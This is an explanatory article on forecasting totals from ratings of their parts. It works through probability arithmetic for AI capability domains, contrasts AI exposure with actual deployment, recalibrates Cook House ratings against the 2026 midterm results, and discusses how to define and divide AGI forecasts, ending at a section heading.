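# Combining ratings of separate domains into forecasts of overall AI capability and deployment

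## What it means to forecast a total from ratings of its parts

To forecast a total from ratings of its parts, a forecaster divides a large, uncertain outcome (the total) into parts (the domains), rates each domain on an ordered scale such as "unlikely" to "almost certain", and combines the ratings into a forecast of the whole. Domains can be seats in a legislature, tasks within a job, occupations, industries or abilities. Forecasters call this process of dividing and recombining "decomposition". MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, quote the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who in 1968 called it "the spirit of decision analysis". The alternative is to forecast the total directly. *The Sum and Its Parts*, a study of how firms forecast demand, gives the example of a retailer that can either forecast demand for a whole region directly or forecast each store and add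 up the results.

Election analysts have worked from ratings of individual races for decades. The Cook Political Report, an American publication, has rated races since 1984 on a seven-step scale from Solid Democrat to Solid Republican, and Jasny, who compiled its archive, counts at least 10,374 forecasts. For AI, the practice goes back to 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers whether machines could fully take over each of 70 occupations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed methods for predicting automation, credits them with the first general ratings of this kind for AI.

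### Five domains and three questions

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how far AI will have come in five domains of work by the end of 2028. The threshold in each domain is that some AI system completes 90% of a fixed set of test jobs to a professional standard, without human help. The forecaster rates each domain in words and attaches a probability to each word. The values are illustrative.

| Domain | Rating | Probability of passing by the end of 2028 |
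|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Almost certain | 0.9 |
| Contract drafting | Very likely | 0.8 |
| Video editing | Likely | 0.7 |
| Warehouse packing | Toss-up | 0.5 |
| Home electrical repair | Unlikely | 0.3 |

To forecast how many domains will pass, the forecaster adds the probabilities and gets 3.2. If the domains are independent, meaning that success in one leaves the chances of the others unchanged, the probability that all five pass is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.076, or about 8%. To find the probability that at least one passes, the forecaster multiplies the chances of failure, 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.002, and subtracts the product from 1 to get 99.8%.

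In symbols, where $p_i$ is the probability for domain $i$ and there are $n$ domains:

$$\text{expected number} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad P(\text{all}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

The sum holds whether or not the domains are independent. Both products need independence.

So the same table can correctly support both "AI almost certain to match professionals" and "AI unlikely to match professionals" as headlines. The question being asked also determines which domain deserves the most study. If new evidence raises home electrical repair from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance that all five domains pass doubles to 15% and the expected number rises by 0.3, but the chance that at least one passes barely changes because it was already close to certainty.

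Errors in the probabilities also affect the two forecasts differently. Suppose each probability in the table should have been 0.1 higher. The expected number should then have been 3.7, modestly above the forecast of 3.2, but the chance that all five pass should have been 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 17%, more than double the original 8%. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors like these, which run in the same direction in every component. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* lists several critics who go further and argue that forecasters who multiply probabilities through a chain of steps reliably end up too low.

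### The steps of the procedure

The example skipped over several choices that a real forecast has to make openly. In order, they are:

1. Choose the total. This means an outcome, a threshold and a date that someone else could check. "All five domains pass" and "at least three pass" are different totals.
2. Divide it into domains. They should cover the total without overlapping, and each should be something a person can actually judge.
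3. Rate each domain on an ordered scale, with a written description of what each step on the scale means.
4. Convert the ratings into probabilities. "Very likely" might become 0.8 by convention or, better, because about 80% of past domains with that rating went on to pass.
5. Combine the probabilities by adding, multiplying or taking a weighted average, whichever the total requires.
6. Allow for correlation, since a surprise in one domain often comes with surprises in others.
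7. Score the forecast when the date arrives, for the domains and for the total.

The total is chosen first because a forecaster who chooses it after rating the domains can pick whichever of 3.2, 8% or 99.8% makes the best story.

Much published work on AI stops short of a forecast. A typical index of occupations has ratings and a weighted average but no probability or date, so it can't be scored. Epoch AI found that, of the methods it reviewed, only expert surveys gave explicit dates. The rest ranked occupations or tasks by how susceptible they were to automation, and a ranking is compatible with almost any timetable.

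### Expected value, spread, correlation and scoring

The 3.2 in the example is an expected value, the average number of passes over many imagined repetitions of the same situation. Each repetition gives a whole number of passes. If the domains are independent, the most likely result is exactly three passes (39%), and the chance of three or more is 78%.

The expected number of passes is easy to confuse with the number of domains that are more likely than not to pass. Suppose each of the five domains has a 0.6 probability of passing. A forecaster who predicts the likelier result for each domain would predict five passes. But the expected number is three, and if the domains are independent, the chance of all five passing is about 8%.

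Spread is how far the result tends to fall from the expected value. The usual measure is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the expected value. For a count of independent domains it has a simple formula:

$$\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i (1 - p_i)}$$

For the five domains this comes to 0.96, so a result one domain above or below 3.2 would be ordinary. The toss-up contributes most to the spread and bookkeeping least, because the outcome of a domain with a probability near 0 or 1 is nearly certain.

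Correlation measures how closely two things move together, on a scale from −1 (always in opposite directions) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (always together). If two domains each have a 50% chance of passing, both will pass 25% of the time when their correlation is 0, 35% when it is 0.4, and 50% when it is 1. Results in different AI domains are likely to be correlated because the same few companies supply the models for all of them, and a cut in spending on computing power would slow progress in every one.

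In the five-domain example, the most extreme case is a strict ladder, in which a harder domain passes only if every easier one does. The expected number of passes stays at 3.2, but the standard deviation grows from 0.96 to 1.66. The chance that all five pass rises from 8% to 30%, which is the chance that the hardest domain passes. The chance that at least one passes falls from 99.8% to 90%, which is the chance that the easiest domain passes. A forecaster can therefore ignore correlation when estimating the expected number, but not when estimating the odds of an extreme result.

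Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 50 domains a 0.8 probability of passing, about 40 should pass. If only 30 do, the forecaster was overconfident, and should give a probability nearer 0.6 the next time a pass feels equally likely. Five domains are far too few to reveal this, which is one reason to keep using the same scale for years.

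Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Someone who knew only that 64% of such domains pass could give every domain 0.64, and over the long run would be perfectly calibrated while offering no help in telling bookkeeping from electrical repair. The Brier score catches the difference. For each question, take the gap between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over the questions:

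$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $o_i$ is the result for domain $i$, and lower scores are better. Suppose the results at the end of 2028 are passes in bookkeeping, contract drafting and warehouse packing, and failures in the other two domains. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.04, 0.25, 0.49 and 0.09, and their average is 0.18. The forecaster who gave every domain 0.64 scores 0.24, and one who gave every domain 0.5 scores 0.25.

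Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and says 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21, while saying 1.0 raises the expected score to 0.30. But the domain scores don't show whether the forecaster allowed properly for correlation. The forecaster who treated the five domains as independent and the one who treated them as a ladder gave the same probability for each domain, so both score 0.18, although one gave a clean sweep an 8% chance and the other gave it 30%. Only the total can distinguish the two, and each forecast includes just one total.

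### Capability, exposure and deployment

None of this arithmetic helps if the ratings concern something other than the total. With AI, people mix up three things in particular.

Capability is what an AI system can do in a test. The five-domain example is about capability because a system passes or fails a fixed set of jobs, whether or not anyone uses it to do them.

Exposure is a rating of how much of a task or occupation AI could do or speed up. The most widely used version comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which rates each task by whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes. In one common form of the measure, a task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with four equally weighted tasks that score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has an exposure of 0.5.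 This number is an average of task scores, not a probability, and it has no date attached. Eloundou and colleagues state that they make no predictions about when the technology will develop or spread.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) also defines exposure as "present-day task applicability" and distinguishes it from a probability of automation. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) says that whether firms adopt a technology also depends on relative costs, law, ethics and culture, and that exposure scores in general don't measure how likely adoption is.

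Deployment means what people actually use, and with what effect. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compared its usage records with the 2023 exposure ratings. The ratings implied that language models could speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations. Claude's recorded use covered 33%. One task with the top exposure score, authorising drug refills and sending prescription details to pharmacies, did not appear in the records. Anthropic suggests several reasons for such gaps, including limits of the models, legal constraints, missing software and the need for a person to check the result. The 33% is a low estimate of overall AI use, since it counts only one company's products and gives half weight to tasks that people do together with the model. Even so, treating the 94% as a forecast of use by early 2026 would have given a figure that was much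 too high.

Anthropic (2026), in the June edition of its Economic Index, linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. The share of their work that users thought AI could do entirely alone was generally below their occupation's theoretical exposure to AI and above the observed use of AI in that occupation. These were regular users, many of them programmers, so the general workforce might answer differently.

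Use also has degrees. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) describes four nested layers: what AI can do, what available tools make usable, what workers use, and what workers hand over. Chat records can't establish whether someone was experimenting or relying on the answer, so Lee and colleagues estimated delegation by measuring how closely each occupation's tasks resembled about 888,000 public instruction files that people had written for AI agents. They designed the index to compare occupations, so a high value means more delegation than in other occupations and can't be read as a percentage of work handed over.

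Exposure is a reasonable guide to which occupations will use AI more than others. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025; revised November 2026) compared its exposure scores with a survey that asked American workers whether they use generative AI in their jobs. Across 141 occupations, use correlated strongly with both exposure to current AI agents (0.57) and the rise in exposure between the chatbot and reasoning-model generations (0.77).

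The exposure score is not a guide to how much workers use AI. In the same paper, mean exposure to AI agents is about 45 on a 100-point scale, and mean adoption in the surveyed occupations is 45%, but the match is a coincidence because the two figures measure different things. The exposure score averages three ratings of tasks (time saved, completion without a person, and the absence of a human advantage). The adoption figure is the share of workers who use AI for any of their work. Neither figure is enough to predict the effect on jobs, because, as Dominski and colleagues point out, a worker whose tasks AI can only partly do may concentrate on the rest.

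Suppose we want to forecast whether, in each of the five domains, at least a tenth of firms will be using AI for most of the work by the end of 2028. Suppose also that this can happen only where AI has passed the test, and that where it has, the chance of such use by the deadline is 40%. Each probability in the table is then multiplied by 0.4. The expected number of domains drops from 3.2 to 1.3. If the domains are independent, the chance of at least one falls from 99.8% to 78%, and the chance of all five falls from 8% to less than 0.1%.

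## How seat ratings become a forecast for a legislature

The longest record of forecasts built from rated parts comes from elections to the US House of Representatives. The House has 435 seats, and a party needs 218 to control it. Each seat corresponds to a domain, and the number of seats a party wins corresponds to the total. The expected number of seats is again the sum of the party's probabilities of winning each one, but its chance of control also depends on how correlated the results are across seats.

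### What "lean" means

The Cook Political Report rates seats on a seven-step scale, with Solid, Likely and Lean for each party and Toss-up in the middle. Its analysts track campaign money, assess the candidates and watch their advertisements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What’s going to happen in the midterm election?* (2026). Inside Elections and Sabato's Crystal Ball, based at the University of Virginia, publish similar ratings. The labels come without probabilities, so anyone who wants to use them in calculations has to look up how often each one has proved correct.

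Jasny did this for Cook's final ratings since 1984. The favoured party won about 94% of "lean" races, 97% of "likely" races and all but two of more than 7,000 "solid" ones. Split Ticket's *What's In A Rating?* quotes slightly higher figures from Cook, over 95% for "lean", which is higher than the word suggests, and over 97% for "likely". It questions what the labels mean if only two points separate them.

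Cook's "lean" ratings have been right about 95% of the time, probably because Cook keeps races with a modest favourite in the toss-up column. An organisation can make "lean" as accurate as it likes this way, but its ratings then give less information about the doubtful races. The Crystal Ball instead picks a side in nearly every race by election day, and its "lean" ratings were right 77% of the time between 2016 and 2022. Among the races Cook left as toss-ups, the Crystal Ball picked 78% of the winners in 2018 and only half in 2022. Both accuracy figures for "lean" are correct, but each applies only to the organisation that issued the ratings.

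The date of the rating matters too. Campbell (2010), in *The Accuracy of the Cook Report's Pre-Labor Day Ratings*, checked the ratings Cook had published by early September in eleven elections from 1984 to 2008. The favored party won 86% of the seats rated "lean" and 95% of those rated "likely".

Campbell's figures also vary a great deal from year to year. Republicans won all 26 of the seats leaning their way in 1994 but only 6 of 16 in 2006. Democrats held 49% of their toss-ups over all eleven elections, but 19% in 1994 and 77% in 1996. In any one year, most toss-ups tend to go to the same party.

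### The president's party in midterms

In September 2026 G. Elliott Morris, a data journalist, looked for a pattern in how rated seats turn out. He runs FiftyPlusOne, a statistical forecasting model that competes with the raters, so he had an interest in finding fault with them. He took Cook's House ratings from 45 days before the midterms of 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2022, and sorted them by whether they favoured the president's party or the opposition.

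| Cook's rating 45 days before the election | Seats | Share the president's party won |
|---|---|---|
| Safe for the president's party | 311 | 100% |
| Likely for the president's party | 69 | 88% |
| Lean to the president's party | 86 | 78% |
| Toss-up | 131 | 33% |
| Lean to the opposition | 37 | 5% |
| Likely for the opposition | 73 | 0% |
| Safe for the opposition | 395 | 0% |

If we pool the two "lean" rows, the favoured party won 83% of the time, close to Campbell's 86%, but the rate was 78% for one side and 95% for the other. The ratings from Inside Elections and the Crystal Ball have the same tilt, and at all three organisations the opposition won 67% of the toss-ups.

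The 33% is based on 131 toss-ups, but they come from only four elections, and results for seats in the same election are far from independent. In the 2018 midterm alone, 28 Republican-held seats were toss-ups, and Democrats, then in opposition, won 23 of them.

### From labels to a chance of control

Morris then turned the 2026 ratings into a forecast in four steps. Cook rated 206 seats as at least leaning Democratic, 208 as at least leaning Republican and 21 as toss-ups.

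The first step is to convert each seat's rating into a probability. The literal reading treats a toss-up as 50% and gives the favourite a 75% chance in a "lean" seat, 90% in a "likely" seat and 97% in a "safe" seat. The recalibrated reading uses the record in the table. Under a Republican president, it gives the Democrat a 67% chance in a toss-up, 22% in a seat leaning Republican and 95% in a seat leaning Democratic.

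The second step adds the probabilities across seats. Cook's ratings give 217 Democratic seats when read literally and 224 when recalibrated. The 21 toss-ups account for about half of the difference, because recalibration raises the Democratic probability in each by 0.17, which adds 3.6 seats.

The third step estimates how wrong the whole set of ratings could be in one direction. For each past midterm, Morris found the single national shift that would have turned the seat probabilities into the actual result. He measured it on the logit scale, which replaces a probability $p$ with the logarithm of its odds:

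$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p_i^{\text{new}}) = \operatorname{logit}(p_i) + s$$

Here $s$ is the shift, and it is the same for every competitive seat. Working on this scale keeps every probability between 0 and 1, and it moves close races more than lopsided ones. Applied to the recalibrated probabilities, a shift of one unit does this:

| Cook's rating | Democrat's chance | After a shift of +1 | After a shift of −1 |
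|---|---|---|---|
| Lean Democratic | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| Toss-up | 67% | 85% | 43% |
| Lean Republican | 22% | 43% | 9% |

The shifts for the four midterms were about +0.8, +0.4, 0 and −1.5, where a plus sign means the opposition did better than its average. Their standard deviation is about 1.0.

The fourth step simulates 20,000 elections. Each one draws a national shift from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.0 and applies it to every toss-up, "lean" and "likely" seat, but not to the safe seats. The Democrats' chance of control is the share of simulated elections in which they reach 218 seats.

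| Ratings | Literal reading | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | 217 seats, 47% | 224 seats, 75% |
| Inside Elections | 217 seats, 49% | 230 seats, 87% |
| Sabato's Crystal Ball | 220 seats, 57% | 231 seats, 89% |
| All three pooled | 218 seats, 51% | 228 seats, 83% |

Adding seven expected seats raised the Democrats' chance of a majority under Cook's ratings from roughly even to three in four, because the expected total was so close to the threshold. Morris's own model at the time had a median of 238 Democratic seats and gave the party a 98% chance of a majority.

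The spread of 1.0 is the least reliable number in the calculation. It is based on four elections, and most of it comes from 2022, when the president's party did far better than usual. Without that year, the spread would be 0.4, and the same 224 seats would have implied a much higher chance of control.

### Simulating the races as independent

On its 2024 page for the *Cook Political Report*, PollyVote, a project that combines election forecasts, converts Cook's ratings into probabilities and runs 100,000 simulations. It treats the races as independent, so the simulations leave out any national shift that would move many races together.

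Suppose Democrats have a 67% chance in each of Cook's 21 toss-ups from September 2026, and every other seat goes to the party Cook favoured. Democrats then need 12 of the 21. If the races are independent, they win at least 12 in 88% of cases. If a national shift with Morris's spread moves all 21 together, that falls to about 68%, though the expected number of seats is almost the same. Running more simulations of independent races doesn't help, since it only makes the 88% estimate more precise.

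This approach failed to predict the change in control of the House in 2010. Gordon (2010), in *Using Expert Assessments to Forecast the 2010 House Election*, treated each seat as independent and based its probability on how Cook's ratings had performed in earlier elections. The September ratings implied that Republicans would win about 209 seats, plus or minus eight, and had a 3% chance of taking the House, but they won 242 seats.

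The forecast erred partly because it lacked a national shift and partly because its weights favored Democrats, who had beaten their ratings in 2006 and 2008. Gordon saw this second risk and ran two alternatives. Weights that treated the parties alike gave Republicans a 37% chance. "Reflected" weights, which gave Republicans the advantage over their ratings that Democrats had in 2006 and 2008, produced 235 seats and a 100% chance, and came closest to the result. Republicans had held the White House in those two years and Democrats held it in 2010, so reflecting the weights amounts to sorting seats by the president's party, as Morris did sixteen years later.

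Gordon got 3%, 37% or 100% from the same ratings, depending on what he assumed about the direction of the surprise. Charlie Cook, who founded the Cook Political Report, had told him that most toss-ups go to the same side in a wave year. Gordon replied that raters who expected a wave would already have moved those seats out of the toss-up column. His argument is reasonable if raters put everything they believe into their labels, but they may not be trying to. In *How to update your beliefs with new polling data*, Morris quotes an unnamed expert as saying that raters don't forecast outcomes the way modellers do. Morris adds that raters know most toss-ups will go to the opposition but haven't called them yet.

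Campbell compared how many toss-up seats each party was defending, without giving any seat a probability. He called the net figure an index of "seats in trouble" and related it to the national change in seats. Together with presidential approval, the index accounted for about 90% of the variation over the eleven elections. This method needs no separate allowance for correlation because Campbell fitted it to national totals, which already reflect any tendency of seats to move together. But eleven elections is a small sample, and fitting past results closely is easier than forecasting the next one well.

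### The test in November 2026

The raters moved many seats at once, late in the campaign. *Sabato's Crystal Ball changes 28 House race ratings* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that the changes, made on 20 October, took Democrats to at least 218 seats. Three days later Cook moved 19 races towards Democrats, according to Political Wire's *Democrats’ Projected Majority Grows* (2026), and on 30 October it moved another dozen. Split Ticket had described the same habit in earlier years, with raters picking up local conditions quickly and national ones slowly. In 2022, for example, Republicans led national polls consistently from January, but the ratings didn't shift decisively until late April. Some of the movement in 2026 was a response to news, though, as Morris and Marriner (2026) found in *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats* that the polls had moved the same way.

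On 30 October, Cook projected that Democrats would win 227 to 240 seats, according to ABC Color's *Encuestas apuntan a la mayoría demócrata más amplia en la Cámara Baja* (2026). By election night, Cook had raised the bottom of its range to 230, and the Crystal Ball's final figure was 239, according to Shutt and Figueroa's *Democrats poised to take US House majority in midterm blowout*. Democrats won 260 seats and Republicans 173, according to Commander's *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (2026), published on 4 December. Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December, and CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* reports that Republicans are favoured in both.

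| Forecast | Date | Democratic seats |
|---|---|---|
| Cook, literal reading | September | 217 |
| Cook, recalibrated by Morris | September | 224 |
| FiftyPlusOne model, median | September | 238 |
| Cook's own projection | 30 October | 227–240 |
| Sabato's Crystal Ball | Final | 239 |
| FiftyPlusOne model, median | Final | About 240 |
| Result, two seats undecided | 4 December | 260 |

Recalibration moved the September forecast in the right direction and covered about a sixth of the distance to the result.

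The miss was too large to come from independent errors in individual seats. Political Wire's *A Dozen More House Races Move Toward Democrats* (2026) quotes Cook's figure of 240 seats for Democrats if they won every seat where they were favoured and all 18 toss-ups. To reach 260, they had to win at least 20 more, all from Cook's Republican columns. "Lean" ratings have historically failed about 6% of the time, so 20 failures would normally take more than 300 such races, and Cook had only 195 seats in its Republican columns, including the solid ones. Cook had warned in the same update that Democrats could take some "lean" and "likely" Republican seats if Republican support collapsed.

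Two of the upsets were in North Carolina's 5th and 9th districts. Cook rated both Solid Republican until 30 October, when it moved them to Likely Republican, according to UA.News' *Cook Political Report shifts 12 House races toward Democrats*. CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* reports that Chuck Hubbard beat the Republican incumbent in the 5th, Virginia Foxx, by 330 votes after a recount. GZERO Media counts the 9th among the seats that few people had thought competitive. Because Cook moved both seats four days before the vote, neither will count against its record on solid seats. But for a forecaster working in September, both were almost certain Republican wins, and Morris's method exempts such seats from the national shift.

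The polls give the most direct evidence of shared error, a single mistake that pushes many forecasts the same way. Pew Research Center (2026) compared polls with results in 27 races for governor and the Senate. The polls understated the Democrat's margin in 26 of them, all but the Pennsylvania governor's race, and the average understatement across all 27 was about 4 points. If the polls in each race were equally likely to miss in either direction, independently of the other races, 26 or more misses on one side would happen about once in 2.4 million elections. The error ranged from under 1 point in Kansas to about 9 in Texas, so treating it as a single national shift is a simplification.

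Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, attributes most of the error to the models pollsters use to guess who will vote. He thinks the samples were politically representative, but many pollsters relied too heavily on whether people had voted before. Pew considers it too early to say what caused the error. Morris also found that the polls missed by an average of 3.5 points, only slightly more than the typical 2.8 since 1998. The seat forecasts still fell about 20 seats short because nearly all of the polling error was in the same direction.

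### How the forecasters scored

Two days after the election, Morris (2026) compared his own model, FiftyPlusOne, with its rivals in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. On control of the House, FiftyPlusOne had the best Brier score at 0.0003. Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's forecasting newsletter, followed at 0.0016, and Decision Desk HQ's model came last at 0.026. Silver Bulletin came first in the Senate and overall across six measures, with FiftyPlusOne second in both. Morris also reports that his model predicted control of each chamber better than the raters did over the whole campaign, and that its calibration on individual seats was better than average.

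The House ranking carries little information. It scores one event, and every model had Democrats as clear favourites, so the best score went to whichever forecaster gave them the highest probability, with or without good reason. Seat counts separate the forecasters better, and their results for the end of the campaign differ from the ranking. When the result stood at 250 or more seats, Morris (2026) put it about ten above his model's median. That makes the median about 240, level with the Crystal Ball's 239 and the top of Cook's range. The model's advantage was in September, when it was already at 238 and Cook's ratings, even after recalibration, were at 224.

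Raters also know things about individual races that polls and past results miss. Morris concedes that they meet the candidates and see a lot of private data. David Wasserman, a senior editor at Cook, said in Friday Reporter's *Not Yet a Sure Thing* (2026) that the best data rarely becomes public. For example, when Morris re-ran his model on the 2016 House elections in an article for Sabato's Crystal Ball (2018), its worst error was in Arizona's 1st district, where the Republican candidate had a scandal that the model could not account for. The Crystal Ball had called the seat correctly. Combining the model with the final ratings gave the exact national total for that year, 194 Democratic seats, but only because six wrong calls cancelled out.

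Both of the top-ranked models in 2026 use expert ratings as an input. *How FLIPR forecasts the midterm elections* (Silver, 2026) describes them as the last layer of Silver's model and probably the least important. FiftyPlusOne corrects the ratings for past bias before using them. Using the ratings alongside other inputs fits their record, since they distinguish well between seats but are slow to reflect a change that affects all of them.

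### What carries over to AI

Someone rating AI domains can borrow most of this method. A label's probability should come from how often that label has proved correct at the same distance from the deadline. It also helps to check whether past misses ran mostly in one direction. The simulation should include a shift that moves every domain at once, because a new training method that works better than the raters expected may improve performance in both contract drafting and bookkeeping, much as the turnout models moved Texas and Georgia together.

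The data will be much harder to borrow. The House has a fixed 435 seats, and each counts as one. A forecaster of AI has to choose the domains, and splitting "office work" into ten parts while leaving "manual work" as one will change the total even if the judgments behind the ratings stay the same. The domains also need weights, because few people would consider home electrical repair and software development equally important to the economy.

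House elections take place on one day, and officials certify the winners, but an AI system might pass a test one month and fail a slightly different version the next, with no authority to settle which result counts. House seats are also contested every two years, which has given Cook's labels a record spanning four decades. Once AI has clearly passed a threshold in bookkeeping, that question is settled, and the forecaster has only one result to learn from.

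Even with all those elections, Morris had only four midterms from which to estimate the national shift. He could at least sort them by which party held the White House, which let him use both Democratic and Republican waves to forecast 2026. AI forecasting has no equivalent of a second party, so a forecaster can't use a few years of surprisingly fast progress to estimate how far progress could fall short of a forecast.

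## Choosing the outcome and dividing it into domains

The wording of the total and the choice of domains can move an AI forecast by decades.

### Stating a total that someone can check

Besides a threshold and a date, a total needs a source that will settle the result. "AI will transform office work by 2030" has only the date. A much fuller example appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and people with a strong forecasting record. In April and May 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and spelled out what would count:

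- A commercially available system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.
- It does so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.
- More than half of the panel agrees, before 2100, that such a system exists.

The last condition provides a judge but makes the result depend partly on the panel's opinion. The median expert gave the event an 80% chance of ever happening and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), not 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, although medians from separate questions can be combined only roughly.

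The total also needs a rule for adding up. In the opening example, the expected count was 3.2 of 5 domains, or 64%. Now suppose the forecaster cares about wages, and bookkeeping accounts for 10% of the wage bill, contract drafting for 10%, video editing for 5%, warehouse packing for 40% and home electrical repair for 35%. The expected weighted share is

$$\sum_i w_i p_i = (0.10 \times 0.9) + (0.10 \times 0.8) + (0.05 \times 0.7) + (0.40 \times 0.5) + (0.35 \times 0.3) = 0.51$$

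A practical advantage of the weighted share is that it can stay the same when a domain is split. If the forecaster splits bookkeeping into invoicing and payroll, each at 0.9, the expected count rises from 3.2 of 5 domains (64%) to 4.1 of 6 (68%), and the chance that every domain passes falls from 7.6% to 6.8% if the domains are independent. The weighted share stays at 51% as long as the two new domains divide bookkeeping's 10% weight between them.

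Requiring every domain to pass is the most fragile rule. If 1,000 independent occupations each have a 99.9% chance of passing, the chance that all of them pass is only 37%. With the same ratings, at least 90% of them would almost certainly pass.

A share also needs a clear denominator. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gives three figures for how far AI has taken over work at AI companies. Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of the work is at or above level 3, "AI collaborates", on a scale from 0 to 5. It also says Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each workday of human labour. These are a share of work, a share of code and a ratio with no upper limit. None gives the share of work that AI does alone, which could be small even if 90% is at level 3 or above.

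### Four ways to divide AI

Forecasters can divide work into tasks using O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. Economists like it because tasks connect to jobs and wages, and because the tasks in one job can differ widely in how easily AI does them. But it is too coarse for specialised work. Epoch AI found that the first task listed for the occupation closest to AI researcher was to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

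In 2026 Epoch AI proposed its own list of more than sixty AI research tasks in six categories, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. One task under running experiments is to watch training runs and catch problems as they emerge. Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts might be automated at very different times. This is a good rule for any forecast of this kind, because a single rating can't accurately describe both the easy and hard parts of a task.

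Some frameworks divide AI capability by mental ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) takes ten domains from the psychology of human intelligence testing, such as working memory and visual processing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses a different set of ten. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The OECD uses nine scales with five levels each. It argues that a short list of abilities is easier to follow than thousands of tasks, and that human abilities provide a stable point of comparison while AI changes quickly.

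**By benchmark.** A benchmark is a fixed test with a published score, so the forecast is easy to settle, but it is harder to decide what the score stands for. People can agree about next year's scores and still differ by decades on when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away. In that survey, forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later.

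Dividing the outcome by economic sector suits a forecast of adoption, because official statistics already sort firms into industries and report their output and employment. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a panel of 272 experts, run by researchers at MIT, that rated 14 sectors for their exposure to harm from AI. The panel rated information and national security highest, followed by finance and insurance. But a sector is hard to judge because it includes many kinds of work. A bank, for example, employs programmers, cashiers and lawyers.

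### Gaps, overlaps and combinations

Domains that are hard to measure tend to be left out. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 O*NET-based tasks. It projects that, if recent trends continue, models will complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. The tasks all involve text that a language model can handle, which excludes work such as warehouse packing and electrical repair, so the projection can't be used as a forecast for work in general.

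Lists of abilities also include some domains that have no good test. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The OECD fills such gaps with expert judgement. Benchmarks have the largest gaps. Epoch AI points out that the software tasks used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, leave out much of real research, such as coordinating five projects at once without clear criteria for success. Even a perfect list of today's tasks can go out of date, because AI systems that do research may never need to write each other the summary memos that human researchers do, and may make progress by methods that no human job includes.

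Domains overlap most when they are abilities. Burnell and colleagues say that their basic faculties overlap and build on one another. If a forecaster gives all ten faculties equal weight, a gain in reasoning counts once under reasoning and again under problem solving. The OECD lists overlapping capabilities among the issues it still has to manage. Task lists can also overlap if they are badly arranged. Epoch AI considered grouping its tasks by stage of model development but decided against it, partly because "writing code for experiments" would have appeared under several stages. Industries overlap least, because statisticians assign each business to only one industry.

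Some domains matter only in combination, so the definition of the total must specify whether a single system needs all the abilities. The OECD's levels describe the best that AI in general can do, and any particular system may lack some of the abilities. The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible mark of human-level intelligence. Nine specialised systems could together meet that standard even if none of them could do a job that needs two of the abilities. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring one system across all ten faculties, against a sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They still recommend testing a system on the whole of the work it will do, since a profile of abilities can't replace that.

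For most forecasts about work, a task list is the best starting point if it includes a domain for "everything else" and at least one that covers doing a whole job from start to finish. Dividing the outcome by ability is better suited to questions about general intelligence, and by sector to questions about adoption.

### Every task or every occupation

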